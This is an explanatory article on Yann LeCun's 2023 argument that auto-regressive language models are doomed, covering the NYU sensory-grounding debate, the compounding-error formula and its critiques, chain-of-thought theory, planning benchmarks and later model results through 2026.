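# Yann LeCun's 2023 argument that auto-regressive language models are doomed

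## The New York debate and what LeCun claimed there

An auto-regressive language model writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on everything before it. ChatGPT made such models famous at the end of 2022. On 24 March 2023, Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University (NYU) who was then also chief AI scientist at Meta, told a public audience in New York that these models were doomed. He argued that nobody could make them reliable, that they do not really reason or plan, and that systems of a different design would replace them. LeCun had won the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, so people took notice. One slide from the talk, showing the formula (1-e)^n, has circulated ever since.

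### How an auto-regressive model writes

The models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network takes in the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, an April 2023 reply on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the example of a text that ends in "ban". The network assigns a high probability to "ana", and the program adds that token to the text. The program then runs the same network on the longer text, and this time a space is the likely next token. This process repeats until the answer is complete. Programs usually pick each token partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so they occasionally pick an unlikely one.

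Only the text passes from one step to the next. The network has no separate memory that holds a plan for the sentence or a record of who ate the banana. Real programs save some intermediate results to avoid repeating work, but those results depend only on the tokens, so they add no information. A wrong token therefore becomes part of the input for every later token, just like the words the user typed.

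The same fact explains why letting a model write out its working can help. A model multiplying 17 by 24 can first write that 17 times 20 is 340 and that 17 times 4 is 68. When it generates later tokens, it can use both numbers to reach 408. Researchers call this intermediate reasoning a chain of thought.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Most then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score better. RLHF changes the network's output probabilities, but the model still writes one token after another, a point LeCun emphasized.

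### The event

LeCun spoke at a debate on the evening before a conference. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness announced the debate, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, for Friday 24 March, from 5:30 to 7:30 pm, at the Cantor Film Center. It billed LeCun, Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning, all of NYU, for "yes", and David Chalmers of NYU, Ellie Pavlick of Brown University and Google, and Gary Lupyan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison for "no". Admission was free, and according to Columbia University's *The Philosophy of Deep Learning* (2023), people who could not get a seat could watch a live stream.

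Chalmers, his NYU colleague Ned Block and Raphaël Millière of Columbia organised the conference that followed on 25 and 26 March. They wrote on its website, NYU's *The Philosophy of Deep Learning* (2023), that it would focus on the philosophy of cognitive science "rather than on topics in AI ethics and safety". LeCun made his remarks about controlling AI systems as part of an answer to a question about meaning.

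In *my question on the debate on whether language models require sensory grounding* (2023), written the same night, an audience member describes the event as closer to a series of independent talks than a debate, and complains that the speakers never clearly defined understanding. A fictional dialogue on the code-sharing site GitHub could be mistaken for a transcript because it uses the debate's title and the speakers' names. iandanforth (2023) last edited the dialogue, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, on 23 March, the day before the debate, and included GPT-4 as a surprise guest.

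### The grounding question and the other five answers

Sensory grounding is a connection between words and perception of the world, or action in it. The worry about machines that lack it goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary can go from one definition to the next forever without learning what any of the words refer to. Harnad held that symbols inside a computer are in the same position until something connects them to the senses, as seeing red does for the word "red". In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models and concluded that a system trained on text alone has no access to meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière returned to the question in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), in the weeks after the debate. It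 had become pressing because language models were producing seemingly meaningful text despite learning from text without any direct contact with the world.

Browning, a philosopher on the "yes" side, had already written on the subject with LeCun. In their August 2022 essay "AI and the Limits of Language", published in the magazine *Noema*, they argued that most of what people know is never put into words, so a system that learns only from words will have a shallow understanding however long it trains.

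Lake, who works on psychology and data science, gave a qualified yes. Some years before the debate, in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, Lake and Murphy (2020) granted that language systems are promising models of how people judge the similarity of words. But they found these systems too closely tied to patterns in text, and too weakly tied to the goals, desires and beliefs that lead people to speak. They judged the systems by what words mean to human beings. A machine could fall short of that standard and still do useful things with language, so their complaint is milder than LeCun's.

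Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, gave the most elaborate argument for "no" in *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (Chalmers, 2023). He started with human beings. Thomas Aquinas held that nothing is in the mind that was not first in the senses. Chalmers countered with a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created in an instant, floating in empty air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, so that he feels nothing. Avicenna thought this man would still be sure of his own existence. Others have added that he could do mathematics and logic, and form hypotheses about the outside world. If so, thinking itself does not require senses, though fully understanding redness or how to ride a bicycle does. Chalmers then said the same of an AI system without sensory input.

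Avicenna's floating man is weaker evidence about language models than about human beings, because he comes into existence "fully developed and perfectly formed", with a mind ready for use, while a language model has to get whatever mind it has from text. Whether text is enough is partly an empirical question, and Chalmers's second argument treats it as one. Some models learn from images or sound as well as text. If the senses raise thinking to a new level, these multimodal models should beat text-only models even on tests that consist purely of text. Chalmers said people expected this before large language models came along. By March 2023 the results were unclear, as multimodal training sometimes gave a small boost and sometimes none. Chalmers took this as "at least some evidence" against the view that cognition depends on sensation. Small differences between the models of one year could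 hardly support a stronger claim.

Chalmers concluded that language models do not need sensory grounding for thinking and understanding in general, or for good enough performance on cognitive tasks, but that they do need it for some sorts of thinking and understanding. His answer to whether current models understand was "mu", a word used in Zen Buddhism to reject a question as wrongly put. He distinguished behaving as if one understands from having the experience of understanding, and thought that current models might do the first but not the second. Beyond that, he said, the dispute is about words.

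Pavlick, a computer scientist, had said something close to this four days earlier on a podcast, Brain Inspired's *BI 163 Ellie Pavlick* (2023). She pointed out that whether a text-only model can learn meaning depends on how meaning is defined. There are many definitions, none of them official, and the answer is definitely yes under some and definitely no under others. She added that researchers knew too little about how the models work internally to say whether they were like people, and guessed that a deep understanding was five to ten years off.

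Lupyan, a psychologist, has a more positive reason for his "no". In the abstract of another talk, *The Role of Language in Human and Machine Intelligence*, he argues that language is powerful training material because it gives learners "ready-made abstractions". People have already sorted the world into kinds and named them, so a learner who picks up the names benefits from the sorting. He argues that human minds get some of their structure from language in the same way.

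### LeCun's claims

LeCun was also billed for "yes", but much of his case had a different target. He made these claims:

- Auto-regressive language models "are doomed", because nobody can make them reliable.
- The reason is that each new token has some chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, so that an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1-e)^n, which shrinks as the answer gets longer.
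- The models do not really reason and do not really plan.
- Within five years nobody in their right mind would be using them.
- Their successors will plan their actions with a world model, that is, a learned model which predicts what the world will be like after a given action.

LeCun had already said most of this online. In posts of February 2023 he wrote that the models neither plan nor reason, that they make things up, and that human feedback can mitigate this but not fix it. In the same posts he called them useful as writing aids. He still thought them useful in July 2023, when he listed first drafts, stylistic polishing and help with writing code among the things they were good for in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), presented at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). "Doomed" was his judgement on where the design could lead, and he accepted that the products were useful.

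The argument from the formula has little bearing on the question debated that evening, because it concerns how a model produces its answers. It would apply equally to a model that had learned from years of video if that model wrote its answers token by token. It would not apply to a system that had seen only text if that system could work out a whole answer before giving it. One can therefore accept LeCun's argument about compounding errors and side with Chalmers on grounding, or reject the argument and side with LeCun on grounding.

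LeCun thinks that a system needs a world model to plan, because it must predict the results of its actions, and that text records too little of the world for a system to learn such predictions from it. In a March 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he called language a very approximate representation of what people perceive and of their mental models, and said that intelligence cannot appear without grounding in some reality. He added that this reality could be simulated. That is a weaker requirement than eyes and ears, and it differs slightly from the wording of the debate.

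LeCun and Lupyan both think that language leaves out most of the detail of the world. LeCun thinks a planner needs that detail, while Lupyan thinks leaving it out is a large part of what makes language such good training material. Chalmers's comparison of text-only and multimodal models is also relevant, but it covers only tasks that both kinds can do in text. Asking a robot to clear a table would be closer to the kind of test LeCun had in mind.

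### How the slides spread

On Sunday 26 March LeCun posted the compounding-error argument as a thread on Twitter. A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("auto-regressive LLMs always err"), preserves the text. He gave the formula and said that training and RLHF can make e smaller but cannot remove the problem. He wrote that a solution would have to make the models "non auto-regressive while preserving their fluency". He also linked to the full set of slides, which he called his "introductory position statement" for the debate at NYU.

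Most of LeCun's case was in the slides, and the thread repeated one argument from it. That argument spread easily because it fits in a post and needs no philosophy. Within days people on LessWrong were copying out the thread and arguing about it, and some of them improved on it. *Contra LeCun* responds largely to a summary by a commenter called Razied, who added a reason, missing from the thread, why one error should lead to more. Razied argued that the model has learned from text written by people, so its own mistakes put it in situations its training has not prepared it for. Some of the later dispute is about Razied's version.

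LeCun kept using the material after the debate. On 12 April he gave an online talk for a research centre in Hong Kong under the same title as the New York debate (CAiRE, *Do Large Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, 2023). At MIT in July, his slide with the formula described the problem as not fixable "without a major redesign". The slide was still in his January 2024 deck, where it says the models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." and are not controllable (LeCun, 2024). PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports the same words from a seminar on 10 September 2025, two and a half years after the debate.

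*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), posted in May on a Stanford computer science site, calls the error-compounding argument the headline objection to auto-regressive models. It gives the argument's most-cited source as a position paper LeCun published in 2022, before the debate. The post accepts the algebra but asks whether errors in working systems are independent of one another and impossible to recover from, as the formula requires.

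## The argument that errors compound with length

### The formula and what it assumes

LeCun's slide shows the argument as a tree. The user's question is the root, every branch is a possible next token, and every path is a possible text. Correct answers make up a small part of the tree. A model that answers token by token starts inside that part and has to stay there at every step. If each token has a chance e of leaving it, the chance of staying is 1-e for one token, (1-e)(1-e) for two, and for n tokens

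P(correct) = (1-e)^n

With e at 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time. The chance falls to a half at 69 tokens and to about four in 100,000 at 1,000 tokens, or some 750 words. Halving e only moves the halfway point to 138 tokens. For a 1,000-token answer to be correct nine times in ten, e must be about one in 9,500. LeCun can therefore grant that better training and RLHF reduce e and still call the problem unsolved, because a smaller e slows the decline but the chance of a correct answer still approaches zero as length grows.

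The Stanford post *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* lists three assumptions behind the curve: e is the same at every position, errors are independent of one another, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun's wording on independence has changed. His MIT slide of July 2023 did not mention it. The slide cited *Faith and Fate*, a May 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues on the limits of transformers, the networks behind most language models, on multi-step tasks. The paper's results concern models that are now more than three years old. LeCun's slides for a Harvard lecture on 28 March 2024 still gave the formula without mentioning independence, but on the Lex Fridman Podcast the same month he called independence "a very strong assumption". He included the qualifier in his keynote at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. MCnad, in *Are LLMs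 Really Doomed?*, a post on a software vendor's blog, quotes it as "assuming independence of errors" and argues that this assumption is LeCun's mistake. PPC Land reports the same qualifier on his slide of September 2025.

The concession weakens LeCun's argument less than it seems to, because exponential decay does not require errors to be independent. Let e_1 be the chance that the first token leaves the correct part of the tree, e_2 the chance that the second token does so if the first did not, and so on. The chance that the whole answer is correct is then (1-e_1)(1-e_2)...(1-e_n), however the errors depend on one another. If none of these risks is smaller than some fixed positive e, the product is at most (1-e)^n. The argument still requires that the risk per token never sinks towards zero and that every departure is permanent.

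Branches of a tree never rejoin, so a model that leaves the correct part of the tree cannot return to it. The value of e therefore depends on what counts as leaving. Suppose a model writes a wrong sum and corrects it two lines later. If the finished answer counts as correct, the model never left the correct part of the tree, and e must include only errors that rule out a correct answer. The rate of such errors may be far lower than the rate of errors a reader notices.

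Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a bound of this kind without assuming that errors at different tokens are independent. An answer of L tokens succeeds with probability at most γe^(-εL), where ε is a minimum chance of a fatal error at each step and γ is a factor of at most 1 that shrinks as earlier errors push the text off course. Majumdar assumes that later tokens never undo an error. A checker that catches errors and resets the text slows the decay by raising γ.

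Majumdar also derives a reliability ceiling for each task, which is the share of the uncertainty about the answer that the prompt resolves. The ceiling is 1 for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs, but lower for a poem, because the prompt doesn't determine which poem the reader wants. Majumdar measures success by closeness to a reference answer, so the poem's ceiling is low partly because many different poems would be acceptable. Since the ceiling for arithmetic is 1, an ε that stays above zero there must come from a defect in the model.

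### Drift away from human text

Razied, the LessWrong commenter from the first days of the dispute, proposed such a defect. Researchers in robotics and self-driving cars know it as the weakness of behaviour cloning, which means training a system to imitate recorded expert behaviour. Suppose a network learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The driver rarely strays towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back from there. When a small error takes the car towards the kerb, the network steers less well, and its next error is likely to be larger. Because an early error can spoil every later step, the expected number of bad steps can grow with the square of the journey's length.

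In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner drives, an expert marks the right action for each situation it got into, and the researchers retrain it with these examples added to the training data. After several rounds, the data cover the learner's own mistakes.

*Contra LeCun* quotes Razied's example for language models, which was chess commentary. At some point ChatGPT writes that the queen was captured when it was not. Chess books do not make that kind of mistake, so the model has learned to treat such a sentence as true, and it then produces nonsensical moves. A DAgger-style fix would require people to correct model-written continuations of, say, every physics book. Razied thought the dataset would have to be many times bigger than the internet.

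This version of the argument is stronger than the slide's, but it weakens LeCun's conclusion. Razied wrote that the problem "is not coming from the autoregressive part" but from training by pure imitation. If so, developers could keep the autoregressive design and change the training. RLHF already does this in part by training on the model's own answers, although a model learns less from a rating of a whole answer than from a correction at the exact point of error.

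LeCun replied on the Lex Fridman Podcast that such training can cover perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that there are too many remaining questions for anyone to cover. He mentioned that replacing a few words of a prompt with their equivalents in another language can turn the answer into nonsense. This is a serious worry about reliability, but it concerns unusual questions more than long answers, since a model could fail an odd question within ten tokens and still answer a common one well over a thousand.

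In the comments on *Contra LeCun*, a defender of the behaviour-cloning argument tried to prove the drift mathematically. Let p be the distribution of human text and q the model's. A typical human text of n tokens has a probability of about e^(-nH(p)), where H(p) is the entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable human writing is. A typical text sampled from the model has, under the human distribution, a probability of about e^(-n(D+H(q))), where D measures how far the model's predictions are from the human ones. Compared with typical human text, the model's text therefore becomes less likely by a factor of

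e^(-nτ), with τ = D + H(q) - H(p)

If τ is 0.01, a 1,000-token text from the model is about 22,000 times less likely than typical human writing of that length. The commenter argued that τ must be positive because a model with access to only part of the preceding text is more uncertain than a perfect predictor. This is true if that is the model's only defect. But sampling can also favour more likely tokens, which lowers H(q) and can make the model's text more probable than typical human text, though perhaps duller.

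Even where τ is positive, unlikely text can still be correct. *Contra LeCun* replies that the exponential factor appears in almost any comparison of long sequences from two different distributions. By the same calculation, a long history book by one scholar is extremely improbable under another scholar's writing habits, but that does not make any date in it false. The relevant test is whether each continuation makes sense given what came before.

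The proof therefore does not show that long answers go wrong, but the original worry remains as a question about generalisation. Training gives a model little direct guidance on how to continue text that no person would have written, so the model may or may not continue it well. Razied repeated the chess example with GPT-4 playing against the chess program Stockfish. GPT-4 made reasonable legal moves for about two dozen turns, much longer than its predecessor, before it lost track of the board and proposed three illegal moves.

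*Contra LeCun* offers a more speculative reason for hope. People use language to describe their own thinking, so a model that imitates enough text might pick up the methods behind it, including methods for spotting mistakes. The author calls this hand-waving. One can also point out that human writing contains more mistakes than recordings of a good driver. Chess books may contain few uncorrected blunders, but forums and textbooks are full of people correcting each other.

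### Errors that a model can correct

Gwern (2023), a pseudonymous writer on AI, raised a more basic objection on Twitter on 27 March 2023, disputing the claim of "monotonic worsening of error", and explained it under *Contra LeCun*. When a model reasons in writing, it can put down a wrong answer, notice the problem and replace it. The chance of error rises and then falls, so it does not have to rise with length. Asked how this solved the problem of behaviour cloning, Gwern answered that LeCun's case depended on a steady rise, and that without one his conclusions did not follow. The objection is right about the formula, but it doesn't establish how often models notice their mistakes.

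A model with two states, on track and off track, illustrates how much recovery matters. The Stanford post proposes it as an alternative to LeCun's curve but gives no measurements, so the rates used here are invented. If a language model has a 1% chance of slipping at each step when on track and a 20% chance of recovering when off track, the share of time it spends on track settles at 0.20/(0.20+0.01), or about 95%, and does not decline as the output gets longer.

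However, some errors cannot be undone. A model working as an agent may delete the only copy of a file or send a message to the wrong person. A false date may go uncorrected because nothing later in the text conflicts with it. A mistake in the last line of an answer cannot be corrected because the text ends there. The last column of the table covers the case where one error in a hundred cannot be undone.

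| Steps | No recovery | 20% chance of recovery per step | Same, but 1 slip in 100 is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% | 87% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 95% | 37% |

The last column again shows exponential decay, but it takes 10,000 steps to reach the level that LeCun's formula predicts after 100. The figures describe the model's state at a given step, which is the right measure when only the final result matters. But for a reader who relies on every line of a long report, every error matters, including those the model later corrects.

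### Whether only a few tokens matter

Another way out is to deny that every token carries the same risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide the text into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical turns, and a remainder that grammar and context largely settle. Their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1-e_key)^k × (1-e_non)^(n-k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of the two groups. They expect e_non to approach zero as context accumulates, and k to grow more slowly than the length of the text, perhaps up to a fixed maximum. If k grew with the square root of n and only key tokens could fail, at a rate of 1%, an answer of 10,000 tokens would contain 100 risky ones and be correct 37% of the time. If k stopped growing altogether, so would the risk from key tokens.

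Arbuzov and colleagues' argument depends on k, the number of key tokens, growing more slowly than n, the total number of tokens. They offer this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on a single benchmark. They also describe the key tokens' share of the text as small and stable, which would mean that k grows in proportion to n and the decay is still exponential, only slower. If one token in ten is key, the length at which the chance of a correct answer falls to half increases from 69 tokens to about 690. Errors in the other tokens could also bring back the exponential decay, unless their error rate falls quickly enough.

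The hypothesis may well hold for some texts and fail for others. A long essay can elaborate a few decisions, while a proof with 100 lemmas has about ten times as many chances for a fatal mistake as a proof with ten.

They also point out that accuracy improves when a program samples several answers and takes the most common one, and argue that this couldn't happen if errors compounded. But it can happen even if errors compound. If 37% of the samples are right and the other 63% are wrong in many different ways, the right answer is still the most common.

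### Measured success at different lengths

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy changes with problem length. They gave five models from that year three repetitive tasks, each with a single right answer, and no access to tools. The models had to replace each letter of a string with the next letter of the alphabet, add two long whole numbers, and multiply strings of Pauli operators (small matrices from quantum mechanics) while keeping track of an overall factor. The researchers usually posed 100 problems at each length, ten to a prompt, and counted an answer as correct only if all of it was.

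If errors were independent, success would fall exponentially with length. Hou and colleagues could reject that curve for all 19 combinations of model and task. Success stayed high for short strings and then fell faster than an exponential would. In the version of the letter task that looked easiest, with a four-letter alphabet, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate had fallen by half at seven letters. With a 13-letter alphabet, GPT-5 reached that point at 167 letters and Claude 4 Sonnet at 16. When adding numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it at 344 digits.

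At half the length where success is 50%, a curve from the middle of the range that the researchers fitted gives 79% success, while an exponential like LeCun's gives 71%. At twice the 50% length, the fitted curve gives about 5% and the exponential gives 25%. LeCun's formula was therefore wrong for these tasks, but beyond a certain length actual success was even lower than it predicted.

The researchers leave the cause open. One candidate is the effect Razied described. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) reported that models become more likely to err when their context contains their own earlier errors, which it called self-conditioning. Some features of the tasks also made them harder. A wrong letter in a string of letters doesn't look wrong, so a model has less chance of recovering than in a calculation whose result looks absurd. Each prompt held ten problems, so longer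 strings also required much longer replies. A model with tools could have done all the tasks with a few lines of code.

Hou and colleagues then split the Pauli task into pieces and prompted the model separately for each. If errors were independent, this would not improve accuracy, because two halves that each succeed with probability (1-e)^(n/2) both succeed with probability (1-e)^n. But the halfway point for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from about 80 positions to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited less under the strict scoring. Even when it had every piece right, it combined two pieces correctly only 82% of the time and three pieces 76% of the time.

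Splitting a task also creates places to check the work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, calculated how good the checks must be if a system keeps every result that passes and retries those that fail. To guarantee 95% success over 100 steps, fewer than about one in 2,000 accepted results can be wrong. Over 1,000 steps, the limit is about one in 20,000. Extra retries cannot make up for a poor check, because they only reduce the chance that the system runs out of attempts.

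Liu and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a task with 100 steps. The system may try each step up to 12 times, the check rejects half of all attempts, and at most two accepted results in 10,000 are wrong. The system then completes the task correctly more than 95.6% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. These limits apply in the worst case, where an accepted error can't be corrected. A system that can go back and repair accepted results can use weaker checks.

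## Whether language models can reason and plan

LeCun's second argument is about how much computation a model does before each token, and it does not depend on errors compounding. In his July 2023 slides for MIT, LeCun wrote that auto-regressive models have "a constant number of computational steps between input and output", and that they do not really reason or plan. He added that people can reason through any number of steps and can split a complex task into smaller ones.

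A language model's network is a stack of layers, each processing the output of the layer below. A model with L layers computes every token in L sequential steps, whether the token completes a cliché or answers a hard question with "yes" or "no". Longer prompts require more computation, since the layers use information from all the earlier tokens, but the network does that extra work in parallel, so the number of sequential steps is still L.

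Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups, and someone reads out a long list of swaps between cups. A person can follow the ball one swap at a time. A model that must name the final cup immediately has only its L layers to work with, however long the list is. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so cover about 1,000 swaps in ten rounds. But longer lists need more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list would still exceed the model's capacity.

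The other half of the complaint is that a model gives its answer too early. If its response begins with "Yes", it has answered before writing any reason for that answer.

Neither complaint depends on LeCun's formula, (1-e)^n. A one-word answer leaves little room for errors to accumulate, but it gets the least computation. A system that computed for an hour on each token could still accumulate errors over thousands of tokens. The natural remedy for too little computation is to write more tokens, but this worsens error accumulation, because by that formula each extra token is another chance to fail.

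### Chain of thought as extra computation

A network with 100 layers performs 100 sequential steps to produce a one-token answer. If it first writes a chain of thought, the last layer's output determines each token, and that token is fed back into the first layer for the next pass. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens therefore makes the sequence about 1,000 times as long, or 100,000 steps. In the cup problem, the model can write down the ball's position after each swap, which makes each step easy. It can also write more when the problem is harder.

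Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that the computational power a transformer gains from generating intermediate tokens depends on how the number of those tokens grows with n, the length of the input.

| Intermediate tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0, a small class that suits massively parallel computation |
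| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with very little memory |
| About n | Every problem of the cup kind, where a fixed number of possible states is enough to keep track |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The main result is that for any Turing machine, there is a transformer that can do with t intermediate tokens whatever the machine does in t steps. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and it reads and writes symbols on a tape. In the proof, the text serves as the tape, and each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To take the next step, the network adds up the past moves to find the machine's position, then looks up what the machine last wrote there.

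Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem assumes an idealised transformer that spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it selects, uses a slightly unusual form of normalisation, and calculates with a precision that increases slowly as the text gets longer. The claim that transformers without intermediate tokens cannot solve the cup problem at every length also rests on an unproved conjecture that most complexity theorists believe. Most importantly, the theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal also thought that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would often be impractical.

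Even so, the result removes the constant number of steps as a reason why these models could never reason. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) later supported this conclusion, reporting that a transformer with no limit on its chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine. LeCun's 2023 slides described his own proposed design as "Turing complete" and contrasted it with language models, which use a fixed amount of computation per token. That contrast does not hold if the model's output can be any length.

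On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, LeCun granted that a model can compute more by writing more, but considered it wasteful to generate many strings of tokens in search of a good one. He would rather have a system search among abstract representations of the whole answer. These representations are continuous, so a small change to one makes a small change in its score, and the system can use those changes to move towards a better answer, which it cannot do with strings of words. His objection has some merit, because a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, which limits how much of each result a chain of thought can pass to the next round.

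But "wasteful" is a much weaker criticism than "do not really reason". Token search is also less blind than the reply suggests, since a trained model tries promising continuations first. LeCun's slides included no measurements comparing the two methods on the same task.

### Planning tests and a rhyme

The 2023 slides cited two papers on these limitations. The first was *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (2022), by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues. It tested GPT-3 models and human volunteers on Blocksworld, a classic exercise in which a planner must turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another by moving one block at a time. The models found a valid plan for only a few per cent of the problems, while about three quarters of the volunteers succeeded.

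The second paper, by Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues in January 2023, distinguished formal competence, such as grammar, from functional competence, which is using language to reason and get things done. They found that models were strong in formal competence but patchy in functional competence. LeCun made the point in terms of the brain, writing that language models at best approximate Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which handle language, and asking where the prefrontal cortex was.

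Later models did much better on planning problems. In 2024 Valmeekam, Kambhampati and Kaya Stechly tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. It solved 97.8% of the same 600 Blocksworld problems, but only 52.8% of a version that replaced the names of the actions and objects with misleading ones. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5, now several generations old, was competitive with LAMA, an established planning program, on a harder set of problems, though it also did worse when they disguised the names. Renaming doesn't change the logic of a problem, so the drop means that the models rely partly on familiar words.

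Such tests measure only a model's output. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looked for planning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a substitute for parts of the network with components that are easier to interpret, many of which respond to a single recognisable idea. They then traced how these components influenced one another on a given prompt, and tested their account by strengthening or weakening components in the real model.

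One prompt included the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, components for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Without intervention, the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" component, it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, the line led up to "green" and no longer rhymed. The intended ending shaped the words before it. This is compatible with the model having no memory beyond the text, because each later step can use the same calculation at the line break.

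The finding covers a short stretch of verse in one model. The substitute network approximates the original, and the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Choosing a rhyme a line ahead is also much simpler than planning a journey. Yet the finding contradicts the simple view that a model picks each word without regard to what comes after.

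### Mathematics and unfamiliar games in 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a far longer piece of reasoning, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution, had been open since 1859. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, rather than a conventional paper.

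The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled it, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers accepted it, and two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

Claude worked with Levent Alpöge, whose letter about the collaboration is quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Alpöge writes that he had Claude combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the model to the right analogue of it. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His example is a construction that the argument has to repeat many times in a chain. For a sum of length X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X, a suggestion he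 expected to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the result amazing but doubted how far it would generalise. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided Claude and that the pair depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over years. Biology, business and robotics have no comparable resource.

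ARC-AGI-3 is a useful second case because it offers no such library. The ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. It is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all the games and that the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), he reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

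One large change in language models since 2023 is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts, a program marks them, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. Models trained this way still write one token at a time with a fixed number of layers, and LeCun said in 2023 that further training would not fix this design. Their successes therefore count against his argument, even though a defender might say that they are no longer the systems he had in mind.

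When an outside checker such as Lean rejects a faulty step, the reliability of the result comes from the model and Lean together, so the result does not refute LeCun's doubts about an unaided model. However, Lean does not propose ideas, so it could verify a chain of length √X but would never have suggested one. LeCun also did not exempt models with outside help in 2023, since his list of things they were not good for included the use of tools as well as "Reasoning, planning, math".

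### The retreat to the physical world

By 2026 LeCun had come to include mathematics among the tasks that language models do well. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, quotes him as saying that they work for coding and mathematics because in both the manipulation of symbols is "the substrate of reasoning". For everyday matters that call for common sense and planning, he said, they are "just never going to get there". In an April lecture at Brown University, he said that such systems "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July, he called them "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video or industrial sensor data, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

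In a debate with the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, which The Decoder reported, LeCun argued that predicting the next token works for language because a dictionary is finite. A model can give every possible next word a probability, but it cannot do the same for every possible next moment of a video. LeCun had already raised the problem of the physical world in his 2023 slides, which noted that any ten-year-old can learn to clear a dinner table and that no robot could.

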